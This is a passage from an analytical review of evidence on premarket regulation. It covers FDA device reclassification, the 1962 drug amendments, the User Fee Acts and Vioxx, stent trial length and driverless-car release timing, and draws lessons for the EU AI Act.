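| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97* | 0.14 | −1.77* |
| Reported life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 | 0.07 | −0.65 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | 0.21 | −0.43 |

An asterisk marks a result that is statistically significant at the 5% level.

### More devices after lighter review

Moving medical devices from Class III to Class II raised patents by about 140% and submissions by about 315%. This is some of the best evidence that strict review deters developers, something launch dates can't show. The timing also helps separate deterrence from delay. Submissions jumped as soon as the new rules began, which suggests that companies already had finished products, some of them on sale in Europe. Patents rose gradually, as they would if companies had started research they would not otherwise have done.

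The percentage increases look large because the starting numbers were small. For each device type, entry by companies that had never submitted a device rose by 600%, from about one company every 14 years to one every two years. Rogers found patents by searching for words in device descriptions, which also picked up related products such as drugs. Counting only patents that a language model classified as describing a medical device cut the rise from 11.6 to 7.8 patents a year, which is still a large increase.

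After devices moved from Class II to Class I, the rise in patents was statistically significant with two comparison groups but not with the preferred one. Prices of medical procedures that use these devices fell by roughly 30%, but the estimated drop was less than half as large when human coders, instead of a language model, linked devices to procedures.

### What happened to safety

Rogers concludes that serious adverse events did not rise significantly after devices moved from Class III to Class II. That is true of the combined count, but reported hospitalisations rose by an estimated three or so a year per device type with each of the three comparison groups. In the main analysis, this rise was statistically significant only with the preferred group, but it was significant with all three under an alternative method that Rogers also ran. In slides for an earlier version of the paper, Rogers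 wrote that the move "may decrease product safety", which fits the evidence better than the paper's statement that severe events do not increase.

Reports could have risen without the devices becoming more dangerous, because companies were submitting about four times as many of them. If use of these devices also quadrupled, and better reporting tripled the recorded share of harm for all devices, a type with 0.25 reported hospitalisations a year would go up to 3. A comparison type that started at the same number, with no change in use, would go up to 0.75. The difference of 2.25 is three-quarters of Rogers's estimate, even though harm per use did not change. Rogers could link only three of the 12 types to insurance claims, too few to adjust for use.

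After the move from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalisations fell significantly relative to the comparison devices. The estimated effect is 1.77 fewer a year per device type, which can't be an absolute fall because the reclassified types had only 0.14 a year before the move. Rogers describes the effect as a reduction of 61 to 71% from the level the devices would otherwise have reached. For both figures to hold, reports for the reclassified types must have at least tripled, while reports for the comparison types rose much more. Recorded harm therefore increased less for the reclassified devices, and whether this means they became safer depends on why the records grew.

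### Liability as a substitute for review

Rogers's main explanation is that the lighter class exposed companies to lawsuits. Until the mid-1990s, US courts often held that FDA review protected the makers of Class II and Class III devices from injury claims under state law. A company whose device moved to Class I lost that defence. It no longer needed a reviewer's approval, but it would have to pay if the device hurt somebody, so it had a reason to spend more on safety than the old rule required. Companies kept the defence when a device moved from Class III to Class II, which in this account is why that move did not improve safety.

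One of Rogers's tests compares large and small firms. If liability drives the response, small firms should respond less, because they can go bankrupt rather than pay a large claim. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. After the move to Class I, the chance of filing a patent that mentioned safety rose by more than 150% among the largest third of firms, and by less among smaller ones. Serious events also fell less among small firms. But Rogers had asset data only for publicly traded companies, so the comparison omits the small private firms with the least to lose.

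The safety patents are useful because they do not depend on injury reports. The chance that a device type had at least one patent mentioning safety in a given year rose from 4.6% to about 8.6%. However, this chance rises with the total number of patents, even if the share mentioning safety stays the same. If patents rose by about 60%, as in the preferred estimate, that alone would raise the chance to about 7%. Much of the increase could therefore come from more inventing rather than more attention to safety.

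Rogers also studied more than 200 device types that the FDA moved to Class I in 2015. Most had already lost the legal defence, so the move should not have made lawsuits more likely. Serious events did not change significantly, as the liability explanation predicts.

The timing of the legal change is a problem for this explanation. The Supreme Court weakened the defence for Class II devices in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the year of the first batch of reclassifications. The 56 types reclassified in 1998 therefore had much less protection to lose, and devices that stayed in Class II had lost it too. Lawsuits might still explain a difference from devices that were always in Class I, but then the court, not the FDA, would have caused much of the improvement. Estimating the effect separately for the two batches would help to settle this, because the 1996 batch should have improved more if losing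 the defence through reclassification improved safety.

### Fiedler's objection

Fiedler offered another explanation for the fall in serious events. MAUDE added new sources of reports in the 1990s, including manufacturers' reports in 1996, just as many devices moved to Class I. The reclassified and comparison devices may have looked alike before 1996 only because the database recorded so little about either.

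Suppose MAUDE captured a tenth of hospitalisations before 1996 and all of them afterwards. One device type causes one hospitalisation a year and another causes five, so they average 0.1 and 0.5 reports a year before the change. Over the four years from 1992 to 1995, the chance of no reports at all is 67% for the safer type and 14% for the more dangerous one. Matching on these records could easily pair the two. From 1996 they have one report and five. If the FDA moved the safer type to Class I that year, difference-in-differences gives

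(1 − 0.1) − (5 − 0.5) = −3.6

The reclassification seems to have prevented 3.6 hospitalisations a year, although neither device changed. The estimate would be biased in this direction if the FDA chose the safest Class II devices for lighter treatment, as it tried to do. Fiedler asks why the agency treated the matched devices differently in the first place. The small numbers before 1996 also make the parallel trends in those years weak evidence.

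### How well Rogers answers it

In the December 2025 version, Rogers accepts that the expansion probably contributed to the large relative falls just after reclassification but argues that it does not explain all of them.

Rogers used the insurance claims to divide serious events by the number of procedures for 15 of the roughly 120 device types that moved to Class I. The fall was somewhat larger and more precise after this adjustment, which makes it less likely that reduced use explains it. But the injury counts still come from MAUDE, and dividing them by procedures does not correct for flaws in reporting. The 15 types are also unusual. Ten are for blood tests, and three of those share a billing code, so the claims do not record which of the three a laboratory used.

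The claims start in 1996 and these 15 types moved later, which leaves about two years of claims from before the move to check for parallel trends. But manufacturers were already reporting to MAUDE in those years, so the expansion should distort this comparison less than the main one.

Rogers's best reply was to analyse manufacturers' reports separately from the rest, which is close to one of Fiedler's suggestions. Serious events in the other reports, which did not have the 1996 jump, also fell after reclassification. Voluntary reports had entered the database only in 1993, so the earlier trend was still based on few years and few events. But the result makes it harder to attribute the whole fall to manufacturers' reports.

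The recall data provide less support than they seem to. Recalls of the reclassified types fell by about half relative to the comparison types, starting around seven years after the change. But the data begin in 2000, after both batches were reclassified, so nobody can check whether the two groups had similar recall rates beforehand. Rogers argues that companies cannot easily hide recalls, but Dubin and colleagues note that recalls depend heavily on adverse event reports, so the two measures can share errors.

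The 2015 reclassification does not help to choose between Rogers and Fiedler. There should be no improvement in 2015 whether lawsuits improved safety in the 1990s or the growth of MAUDE created a false improvement then, because companies' legal exposure did not change in 2015 and manufacturers had already been reporting for almost 20 years. The 2015 result does answer a different worry, that companies stop reporting injuries when their devices move to Class I.

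The evidence makes a large rise in harm after the move to Class I unlikely, but it is much less certain that devices became safer. Limiting the study to the 1998 batch, with 1996 and 1997 as the baseline, would remove the largest jump in reporting. Researchers who repeat the work should also add the separate files that the FDA publishes, because the main database may omit reports that companies made under special arrangements before June 2019, according to the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*.

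### Which products the estimates cover

Rogers's estimates apply to devices that the FDA judged suitable for lighter rules. None of the 12 types that left Class III was life-sustaining, and the agency expected the remaining controls to be enough. Fiedler doubts that these results generalise to other Class III devices, and is somewhat less worried about the move from Class II to Class I. Most Class II devices still need clearance, so the larger effects on innovation come from making strict review lighter, not from ending it.

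The effect of reclassification also seems to depend on how long a device type has existed. For each type, Rogers estimated the safety effect as the change in the share of reports that were serious, then compared it with the type's age. The fitted effect changed from harmful to protective at about 30 years for the move from Class III to Class II and about 63 years for the move to Class I. Rogers suggests that older devices have known faults, which standards can address without a review of each product. Neither threshold is precise, because the 30-year figure comes from only 25 device types and a language model supplied many of the introduction dates.

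Most AI systems on sale are much less than 30 years old, but age may be a poor guide to how well people understand them. A rare fault in a hospital bed might take decades to appear, while one in a chatbot with millions of users could appear within a week. Because updates can introduce new faults, a better test for AI would examine whether the effect of lighter rules varies with how much a system has been used since its last major change.

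Liability may also work differently. American companies face class actions and punitive damages, and Rogers's model predicts that safety spending could fall after deregulation in a country that strictly caps damages. People must also know whom to sue, which is much harder for a rejected job applicant than for a patient whose implant breaks. The EU's 2024 product liability directive covers software, but it compensates people for losses such as injury and property damage, not for an unfair rejection. Large AI companies could pay for many ordinary harms, which makes them more like the firms that responded most in Rogers's study. Even they might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Rogers suggests compulsory insurance for small companies, so that insurers have a reason to check their products.

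Finally, removing a rule can have different effects from introducing one. By the time the FDA moved a device to Class I, its makers had often spent years meeting the old requirements, and they could keep the tests and designs they had developed. A new AI provider has no such history, so adding review could improve safety even if removing it from old devices did no harm. It could also raise costs without benefit if providers already run the tests that a review would require.

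## Weighing harm prevented against benefits delayed

Rogers found that lighter review led to many more medical devices and possibly to more injuries. A government has to weigh both results to decide whether to keep a rule, so researchers have to express them in one unit, usually money or life-years (one extra year of life for one person). Economists have tried this for drugs since the 1970s, and their answers have often depended on one or two assumptions about what a drug is worth or how many people it hurt.

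### Peltzman's case against the 1962 drug law

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, first estimated how many new drugs the US would have had without the 1962 amendments. His model predicted each year's new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already introduced. Fitted to the years 1948 to 1962, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, but companies introduced only 16 a year. The model also reproduced the fall from 63 new drugs in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, which partly answers the objection that the decline had already begun, though it rests on only 15 years of data.

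He then estimated what the missing drugs were worth to patients, using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, this is the area of a triangle:

surplus = ½ × (highest price any buyer would pay − actual price) × quantity sold

For the drugs introduced in a typical year, the surplus was $51.9 million a year before the law and $9.9 million a year after it. Discounting counts a future benefit as worth less than the same benefit now. At a 10% discount rate, losing $42 million every year is equivalent to losing $420 million today (42 ÷ 0.10).

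Peltzman weighed the losses from having fewer new drugs against the money that patients no longer wasted on useless ones. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, sales would have fallen as doctors learned the truth. But drugs introduced from 1960 to 1962 had 8.3% of prescriptions in their categories after both one year and four years, so he concluded that there had been little waste to prevent. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* summarises the final figures as savings of about $100 million a year, losses of $300–400 million from fewer drugs and less information, and another $50 million lost to weaker competition, for a net loss of $250–350 million a year.

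The main criticism was that sales do not show what a drug is worth. Doctors choose drugs without paying for them or suffering the side effects, and as Seidman explains, they learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. Doctors who prescribed a useless pill for an illness that clears up within a week anyway would see their patients recover and keep prescribing it. Sales would stay level for years, so Peltzman's method would count the pill as effective.

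Peltzman also compared his results with expert opinion, which gave him mixed support. Committees that chose which drugs California and Illinois would pay for listed 43% and 31% of the drugs introduced from 1946 to 1962, and 29% and 27% of those from 1964 to 1970, so they did not treat the older drugs as worse. But in the American Medical Association's evaluations, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960 to 1962 looked ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 later ones. The law's supporters would expect this drop from 20% to 10%, although chance could explain it. Peltzman gave more weight to the money wasted, which was about a third of the surplus in both periods, so he argued that the law had worked like an arbitrary quota on new drugs.

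His estimated net loss of $250–350 million also leaves out the safety benefit of putting drug tests under FDA control, as the 1962 amendments did. Before then, companies could give unapproved drugs to doctors for testing with little supervision. Seidman reports that about 20,000 Americans received thalidomide this way, and that ten women who took it early in pregnancy had babies with deformities.

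Peltzman weighed safety in a longer study. According to Reason's *Trends* (1973), he estimated that delaying a typical major advance, such as streptomycin for tuberculosis, would cost about $1 billion, while preventing a typical disaster, such as thalidomide, would save about $100 million. He thought the delayed advance was at least as likely as the disaster. Seidman calls this analysis highly speculative because nobody knew how often either would happen. At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA objected that it could not put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. It also said, without measuring either, that the benefits of regulation far outweighed the risks.

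### Faster drug review in life-years

The User Fee Acts, which sped up FDA reviews from 1992, gave economists a second chance to measure harms and benefits in the same units. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) used estimates of how long each drug would have waited for approval without the Acts. For 284 drugs with sales data, they delayed sales accordingly and recalculated their value in 1992 dollars, discounting at 3% a year. Net of production costs and the fees, selling earlier was worth about $11 billion to the companies.

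Patients' gains were harder to estimate because sales do not show what patients would have been willing to pay. In the low case, Philipson and colleagues assumed that companies captured all of a drug's value until its patent expired. In the high case, they assumed that patients gained half as much as companies while the patent lasted, and more afterwards. The totals below do not always add up because of rounding.

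| | Companies | Patients | Total | Life-years, at $100,000 each | Life-years, at $300,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | $11 billion | $7 billion | $18 billion | 180,000 | 60,000 |
| High case | $11 billion | $19 billion | $31 billion | 310,000 | 103,000 |

Philipson and colleagues calculated the widely quoted gain of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years by dividing a sum of money, much of it company profit, by an assumed price for a year of life, so the figure is not a count of people who lived longer.

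There were too few withdrawals to reveal a real difference in harm before and after 1992, and nobody could tell which of the withdrawn drugs the FDA would have approved without the Acts. They therefore calculated an upper bound, a figure the true harm should not exceed. If even that were smaller than the gain, the Acts would have done more good than harm, whatever the exact figure.

To make the bound extreme, they assumed that without the Acts, none of the nine drugs submitted under them and later withdrawn would have reached patients. They also assumed that the drugs had no benefits and caused every death reported to the FDA in connection with them, and that each person who died would otherwise have had a normal life expectancy. The 3,252 reported deaths came to 55,601 lost life-years, or about 17 per death.

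This looks far smaller than 180,000, but the margin depends on the dollar value placed on a life-year. In 1992 dollars, the loss is $4.4 billion at $100,000 per life-year. In the low case, the Acts produce a net benefit if a life-year is worth less than about $400,000. If only patients' gains count, the threshold drops to about $160,000. The bound also leaves out about 16,000 reported hospitalisations, which Philipson and colleagues acknowledged could outweigh the gains if valued highly enough.

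### The 2024 reassessment

The more serious problem was that the count of deaths came from reports to the FDA, which can easily miss a danger like that of Vioxx. It included only 1,349 deaths linked to the drug. A reassessment published in 2024 replaced this figure with one based on a study that compared patients in a Californian health plan who took Vioxx with those who took other painkillers. Applying the study's results to all US prescriptions implied that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks. About 44% were fatal, which makes 38,720 to 61,600 deaths.

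At 16.2 years lost per death, Vioxx alone caused a loss of 627,000 to 998,000 life-years, more than ten times the supposed upper bound for all nine drugs. The reassessment valued this loss at $32–232 billion, depending on the discount rate and the dollar value assigned to a life-year. Subtracting it from the highest estimate of the Acts' benefit leaves a net loss of $1–201 billion. The original estimate was not an upper bound, despite its extreme assumptions about causes and benefits, because the data captured fewer than 4% of the deaths.

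The new result also has a weakness, because it attributes all the harm from Vioxx to the Acts, although it is unclear whether the FDA would have rejected the drug without them. If a slower review would only have delayed Vioxx by six months, about a tenth of its time on sale, the Acts would be responsible for roughly a tenth of the harm. At $100,000 per life-year and 3% discounting, the total harm is about $49–77 billion, so a tenth is $5–8 billion, well below even the low estimate of the gain.

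If a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, the Acts look like a serious mistake. Using the low estimate of the gain ($18 billion) and the high estimate of the harm ($77 billion), the Acts break even if there was a 23% chance that they caused the approval. With the high gain and the low harm, the break-even chance is about 64%. Nobody has measured the actual chance. A slower review of the same application would have stopped the drug only if reviewers had spotted a warning in the data or demanded a larger trial. An FDA official dismissed the estimated deaths as the product of a mathematical model, and the calculation leaves out the benefit of Vioxx's pain relief.

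One drug, Vioxx, determines whether a policy that affected hundreds of drugs was a success. Average withdrawal rates don't show this, because they count Vioxx the same as a drug that harmed a few dozen people.

### How long should a stent trial be?

Grennan and Town asked how much testing a regulator should require. They studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a blocked heart artery, from 2004 to 2013. Stents sold in the US had typically gone through trials with 1,313 patients before launch. Only a fifth of European stents had a published trial before launch, typically with 280 patients. But Europe had 39 stents on sale in an average month, compared with 11 in the US, and stents sold in both markets reached Europe ten months earlier on average.

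Some stents were on sale in Europe while their makers ran the larger American trials. As the trials went on, European doctors used these stents more, and their use fluctuated less, which suggests that doctors were learning how good the stents were. Stents without American trials showed neither pattern clearly. Grennan and Town concluded that doctors learned a great deal from trials and almost nothing from everyday use, because nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened next.

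Their model turns this into a trade-off. Each stent has a true quality that nobody knows at first. Tests give noisy information about it, and uncertainty (σ) shrinks as information accumulates. With their estimates, after T extra months of American-style trials,

1/σ² ≈ 10.4 + 18.8 + 1.6T

What doctors know from the usual spread of quality among new stents contributes a precision (the inverse of variance) of 10.4. The tests Europe already requires add 18.8, and each extra month of testing adds 1.6. Uncertainty, measured as the standard deviation, falls from 0.19 with no extra testing to 0.14 after 12 months and 0.12 after 24, so the second year reduces it about half as much as the first.

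Doctors avoid products whose quality is uncertain. In the model, a stent's appeal is therefore its expected quality minus penalties for uncertainty and price. Without testing, 12.5% of patients examined for blocked arteries would get a stent, compared with 24% under European testing and 27.9% with 12 extra months of testing.

Each extra month of testing keeps a new stent from patients for a month longer and costs its maker about $1.6 million, so some makers may decide not to bring one to market. Grennan and Town calculated the best trial length twice, first assuming that this expense deters no maker and then overstating how many it deters. The combined benefit to patients and companies was greatest with 16 to 17 months more testing than Europe required, which would have raised that benefit by 4–6%. The American system delayed stents by 10 months on average, and the more advanced drug-coated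 ones by 17 months, so its testing requirements were close to the best length.

#### The assumptions that matter most

The best trial length depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the best number of months of trials beyond the European requirement.

| Assumption | If costs deter some makers | If costs deter nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 16 | 17 |
| Europe also learns from American trials | 6 | 13 |
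| Trials cost five times as much | 0 | 17 |
| New stents vary half as much in quality | 0 | 1 |
| New stents vary twice as much in quality | 18 | 19 |
| Each month of trials teaches half as much | 6 | 13 |
| Each month of trials teaches five times as much | 9 | 11 |
| No stents on sale before 2004 | 7 | 8 |

The second row weakens the case against the European rules. Europe could benefit from American trials without requiring them. When the model includes this, the gain from stricter European testing falls to between 1% and 3%. If the US had also dropped its extra testing, Europeans would have been about 6% worse off.

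Learning after release matters even more. If doctors could learn as much from everyday use as from trials, at no extra cost, the best policy would require no trials beyond the European ones. The total benefit would then be up to 18% higher than with the best premarket testing alone. A government that finds it hard to collect good data after release therefore has a stronger case for strict premarket rules.

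The model also omits some effects. Europe and the US both required basic safety tests, so Grennan and Town could not estimate what those tests were worth. Their results concern how well stents work, not the risk of disasters. They also did not study whether strict rules discourage companies from inventing new stents, an effect that Rogers's patent data suggest can be large. Like Peltzman, they inferred quality from what doctors chose, but they had better grounds for doing so because the stents that doctors preferred also tended to lead to fewer repeat procedures in clinical trials.

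### Standards that depend on the disease

A regulator can also adjust how convincing the evidence must be. A common standard for drug trials accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Bayesian decision analysis chooses this threshold by weighing how likely each mistake is, given what people believed before the trial, and how much damage it does:

expected loss = (useless drugs approved × harm of each) + (good drugs rejected × harm of each)

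Suppose companies test 2,000 drugs, half of which work, in trials large enough to detect 80% of the working drugs at the usual standard. Under a looser standard, with a 25% chance of approving a useless drug, the same trials would detect about 98% of the working drugs.

| | Useless drugs approved | Working drugs rejected | Loss if both errors are equally bad | Loss if rejecting a working drug is ten times worse |
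|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% standard | 25 | 200 | 225 | 2,025 |
| 25% standard | 250 | 17 | 267 | 420 |

The strict standard is slightly better when approving a drug that doesn't work is as bad as rejecting one that does. For a deadly disease with no treatment, rejecting a working drug is far worse, so the loose standard is much better.

Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat applied this method to 25 of the deadliest diseases in the US, using data on the illness and death each one causes. The best threshold was roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was below 2%, stricter than the usual standard. These results depend on estimates of how harmful a useless drug's side effects are and how many tested drugs work. But they show why a single standard is probably too strict for some products and too lax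 for others. The same applies to AI, where a tool that detects an untreated disease and one that ranks job applicants may both count as high-risk.

### The cost of waiting for near-perfect driverless cars

In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, modelled what happens if a government waits for driverless cars to become almost perfect. They compared releasing the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying how fast people adopted the cars and how fast the cars improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all the futures over 15 years and in all of them over 30 years. In many, the 30-year difference was more than half a million lives.

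Self-driving cars that are only 10% safer than human drivers save few lives at first. If they did a tenth of all driving in a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, they would prevent about 400 of those deaths. Most of the benefit comes later, because early release lets the cars replace human drivers sooner and gives developers more driving data to learn from. The case for early release could therefore be wrong if early crashes frightened the public and set adoption back by years, or if developers could learn nearly as much from simulations and test tracks.

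RAND's model and the stent study support different conclusions largely because they rest on different assumptions about learning after release. Doctors learned almost nothing from everyday use of stents, whereas a driverless car records every trip and its developer can send a fix to the whole fleet. Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer injury crashes than their human benchmark, which exceeds RAND's 75% threshold, but RAND's thresholds concerned deaths.

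Other AI products fall between these cases. A chatbot provider can see millions of conversations but usually not what users did with the answers. The provider of a hiring tool sees who was hired but never finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. Premarket tests are more valuable for products whose providers can learn less from use.

### Rare disasters

The hardest case for any of these methods is a disaster that may never have happened before. Suppose that a premarket rule delays an AI product, which costs its users $200 million in lost benefits, and that the product could cause a disaster costing $50 billion. If p₀ is the probability of the disaster without the rule and p₁ the probability with it, the rule is worthwhile when

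(p₀ − p₁) × $50 billion > $200 million

Dividing both sides by $50 billion gives p₀ − p₁ > 0.004. The rule breaks even if it cuts the probability of disaster by 0.4 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.6%. The assumed size of the disaster is plausible, since the harm from Vioxx alone was about $49–77 billion by the 2024 reassessment's figures.

Researchers can't detect such a small change with recall data. By the sample size formula used earlier for recalls and injuries, a study would need about 7,800 comparable products in each group to distinguish a 1% disaster rate from a 0.6% rate. The group without the rule would have about 78 disasters, costing $3.9 trillion. Counting ordinary recalls doesn't solve the problem either, because a rule may reduce minor faults without affecting the rare ones that matter most, or the reverse.

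#### The argument for precaution

Supporters of strict rules can therefore argue that a study finding no change in recalls provides almost no evidence about whether a rule is worthwhile. They can add that wrongly delaying a product is easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. A government that delays a harmless product can approve it later, and users lose some months of benefit, but nobody can recall a virus that has escaped. Delay also gives researchers time to learn how likely the disaster is, so a temporary rule can be worthwhile even if officials later decide that the product was safe.

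#### The objection that any rule would pass

Critics reply that the same argument could justify a useless rule. If a government required every AI provider to print its documentation on blue paper, at a total cost of $200 million, supporters could claim that the rule breaks even by cutting the probability of a $50 billion disaster by 0.4 percentage points. No recall data could refute them. If the rule cost ten times as much, they could assume a disaster ten times as large.

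Opponents of rules can use the same trick. A delayed AI model might have helped stop a pandemic or repair a flaw in the power grid before attackers found it. If such a disaster would also cost $50 billion and the delay makes it 0.4 percentage points more likely, the two effects cancel out. Peltzman's comparison of streptomycin and thalidomide had the same weakness.

#### Making the probabilities testable

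Both sides can be held to more than assertion by splitting the reduction into two parts:

p₀ − p₁ = share of products that would cause a disaster × share of those that the rule would stop

A premarket rule can prevent only the harm that products would otherwise cause. If one product in 1,000 would cause the disaster, even a perfect rule prevents an expected loss of only $50 million, a quarter of what the delay costs. Past launches can help set an upper limit on the risk. If 750 comparable products had been released without a disaster, the rule of three would put the risk below 0.4% per product, and the premarket rule could not be expected to break even. This check is weaker for AI models that can do things no earlier model could, since there may be few or no comparable launches.

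The share that a rule would stop is easier to measure, using the planted-fault test described earlier. If the required checks find 20 of 50 planted faults (40%), the true share is probably between 26% and 54%, allowing for chance. If 1% of products would cause a disaster, the rule then prevents an expected loss of $130–270 million, which may or may not exceed the $200 million cost of delay. At 3% the rule is worthwhile even if it stops only 26%, and at 0.3% it is not worthwhile even if it stops 54%. These estimates assume that the planted faults resemble real ones, which is hard to ensure for a kind of disaster that nobody has seen.

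## What the first studies of the EU AI Act measured

Nobody has yet measured how the AI Act's main premarket checks affect products, because the high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027. Most early studies of the Act's effect test whether investment, patents or approvals changed once companies knew that rules were coming. These studies can detect how companies reacted in advance, and surveys can show what companies expect to pay. None of this research measures injuries, unfair rejections or any other harm, so it can't show whether the Act makes AI safer.

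Studies of the EU AI Act can differ in which event they use as the start of the rule, what outcome they count and what they compare that outcome with, so a reader needs to know all three to judge a study.

### Four comparisons around the 2021 proposal

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than three years before it became law, and the early studies mostly look for changes after that proposal. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined AI health devices. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) counted patents. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, looked at share prices. Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies, allows a similar comparison for AI start-ups.

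| | Outcome | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graham and Nur Akcan | Approvals, patents and venture funding for AI health products | Before and after the announcement, over six years | No sustained significant change, except in data from the OECD |
| Tomić and Dragičević | AI patent applications in Europe | Growth from 2016–20 to 2021 in the EU, the US and the rest of the world | EU +98%, US +79%, rest of the world +102% |
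| Crunchbase data | New AI start-ups | EU and US, before and after April 2021 | Significant fall in the EU relative to the US |
| *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* | Share returns around the proposal | Firms with a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring, against other firms | Higher returns for the EU-based AI hirers |

### AI health devices

While the Act was still a proposal, the device industry's trade association COCIR warned that the overlap between the Act and the device rules would make venture capitalists less willing to invest in EU companies. Graham and Nur Akcan tested concerns like this using data from the FDA, the OECD, a register of health AI products and an international patent database. They found no lasting, statistically significant change except in the OECD data, where the averages for EU and non-EU countries differed. That difference may have existed long before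 the announcement, so it isn't evidence of an effect.

Il Sole 24 Ore cited the result to answer critics who had warned that start-ups would move their research abroad. The result is weak evidence against that warning, because most devices approved in 2022 were already in development when the Commission proposed the Act. If a developer gave up on a new device in 2021, the effect on approvals might not appear for several years.

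The EU's stricter medical device regulation began to apply in May 2021, five weeks after the Commission proposed the AI Act, so a fall in approvals could have come from either law. The lack of a fall is also hard to interpret, because rapid growth in the number of AI devices everywhere could have hidden a modest loss from both laws.

### Patents

Tomić and Dragičević studied the AI Act alongside the EU's data protection law and its climate programme, the Green Deal. They used a database of 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. EU patents did not fall in absolute terms after any of the three, and AI patents grew faster in the EU than in the US. They conclude that their evidence refutes the claim that these laws suppressed innovation.

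For the AI Act, this conclusion rests on a single year of "after" data, 2021, and companies must have done much of the work behind that year's applications before they could read the proposal. The result also depends on the comparison group, because growth in the EU was 19 percentage points higher than in the US but 4 points lower than in the rest of the world. Research and development spending as a share of the economy rose by 4.4% in the EU after the proposal and by 10.5% in the US, but Tomić and Dragičević point out that this gap had been widening since 2005 and did not widen faster when any of the three packages arrived.

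The field is growing so fast that a rule could slow patenting substantially without causing an absolute fall. If AI patents would have doubled from 100 to 200 without a rule, and the rule cut that increase in half, they would still rise from 100 to 150.

Tomić and Dragičević also built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries like the mix of states in the Louisiana e-cigarette study. Their mix for AI was half American, with smaller shares from Britain, South Korea and Switzerland. After the proposal, AI's share of EU patents was 3.8 percentage points higher than in the mix. To see whether chance could explain the gap, they repeated the calculation for each of the 11 comparison countries, as if that country had passed the Act. The EU ranked seventh of the twelve, which gives

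p = 7/12 ≈ 0.58

A gap of this size is therefore unremarkable. But the ranking has only twelve places, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/12, or about 0.083. The test could not have found a significant effect at the usual 5% level, even if the gap for the Act had been larger than every placebo gap.

In another test, EU patents on AI followed a running count of 17 EU policy documents more closely than they followed the 2021 proposal. Tomić and Dragičević take this as a sign that companies respond to years of policy signals rather than to a law's official dates. That may be true, but a running count can only go up, and AI patents were going up too. Officials also probably wrote more about AI because the technology was booming. As a check, the researchers moved the event three years earlier, and the AI data still showed an apparent effect. They interpret this as anticipation, but it could equally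 mean that the EU was already on a different path from its comparison countries, which would violate the parallel-trends assumption.

The EU funded AI while it was regulating it. Tomić and Dragičević found a correlation above 0.95 between their measure of this funding and the timing of the rules, so their data can't separate the effects of the two. They describe their AI result as the combined effect of rules and subsidies. Rules that discouraged some companies and subsidies that encouraged others could have produced that result.

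### Start-ups and share prices

The strongest sign of deterrence is that the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell relative to the US after April 2021, according to Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 start-ups from 2005 to 2023. This relative decline persists under several changes of method, including comparisons that add other regions. An early effect of the Act on start-ups is plausible because a founder with no product yet can easily choose another country or idea.

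A relative fall doesn't mean that Europeans founded fewer companies, however. If the EU stayed at 1,000 new AI start-ups a year while the US went from 2,000 to 3,000, the ratio of EU to US start-ups would fall by a third. Databases of this kind also tend to add young companies late, often after they first raise money. If European founders raise money later than American ones, the databases will undercount European start-ups by more in the most recent years.

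The share-price study has a much more precise date. An event study compares a company's return over a few days with the return predicted by its usual relationship to the market, so events a year later can't affect the result. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* found that companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns around the proposal, and that the effect was stronger for high-risk AI. The paper attributes this to experience with EU regulation becoming more valuable. A draft of the Act had leaked about a week before, so investors may have reacted to part of the news early, which would make the measured effect too small.

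These returns are also relative, so the proposal could have lowered the value of every AI company but hurt those with EU experience least. Knowing the rules already can give companies an advantage over newcomers, so higher returns for established firms are compatible with fewer start-ups. Investors in established firms gain from that advantage whether or not the products become safer.

### ChatGPT and the swings in venture capital

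In studies that follow the EU economy for several years after the AI Act was proposed, larger events can obscure the Act's effects. Venture capital reached a record in 2021, when interest rates were very low, and fell sharply over the next two years as rates rose. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, investors put large sums into AI companies, most of all in the US. The Act became law in August 2024, during that boom.

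An index of AI hiring in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) shows how much the choice of date can matter. The table averages the yearly medians for 27 countries.

| Years | Average of the yearly medians |
|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 2.7 |
| 2021–2023 | −3.5 |
| 2024–2025 | 7.4 |

A before-and-after study would find that the Act cut AI hiring by about 6 points if it used the 2021 proposal as its event, but raised hiring by about 11 points if it used August 2024. The downturn and the recovery could explain both results even if the Act had no effect.

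A comparison with the US removes these shocks only if they affected both places equally, and ChatGPT probably didn't. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after its release, the number of new small firms rose most in places with more AI skills. When the researchers sorted places by business activity unrelated to AI, the estimate was about 85% smaller. The US had most of the leading AI companies before 2022, so its start-ups should have gained more from the boom, and the EU would have fallen behind even without the Commission's proposal. Ending the data in November 2022 would partly check the Crunchbase result. This leaves 19 months after the proposal, though they include the start of the fall in venture capital.

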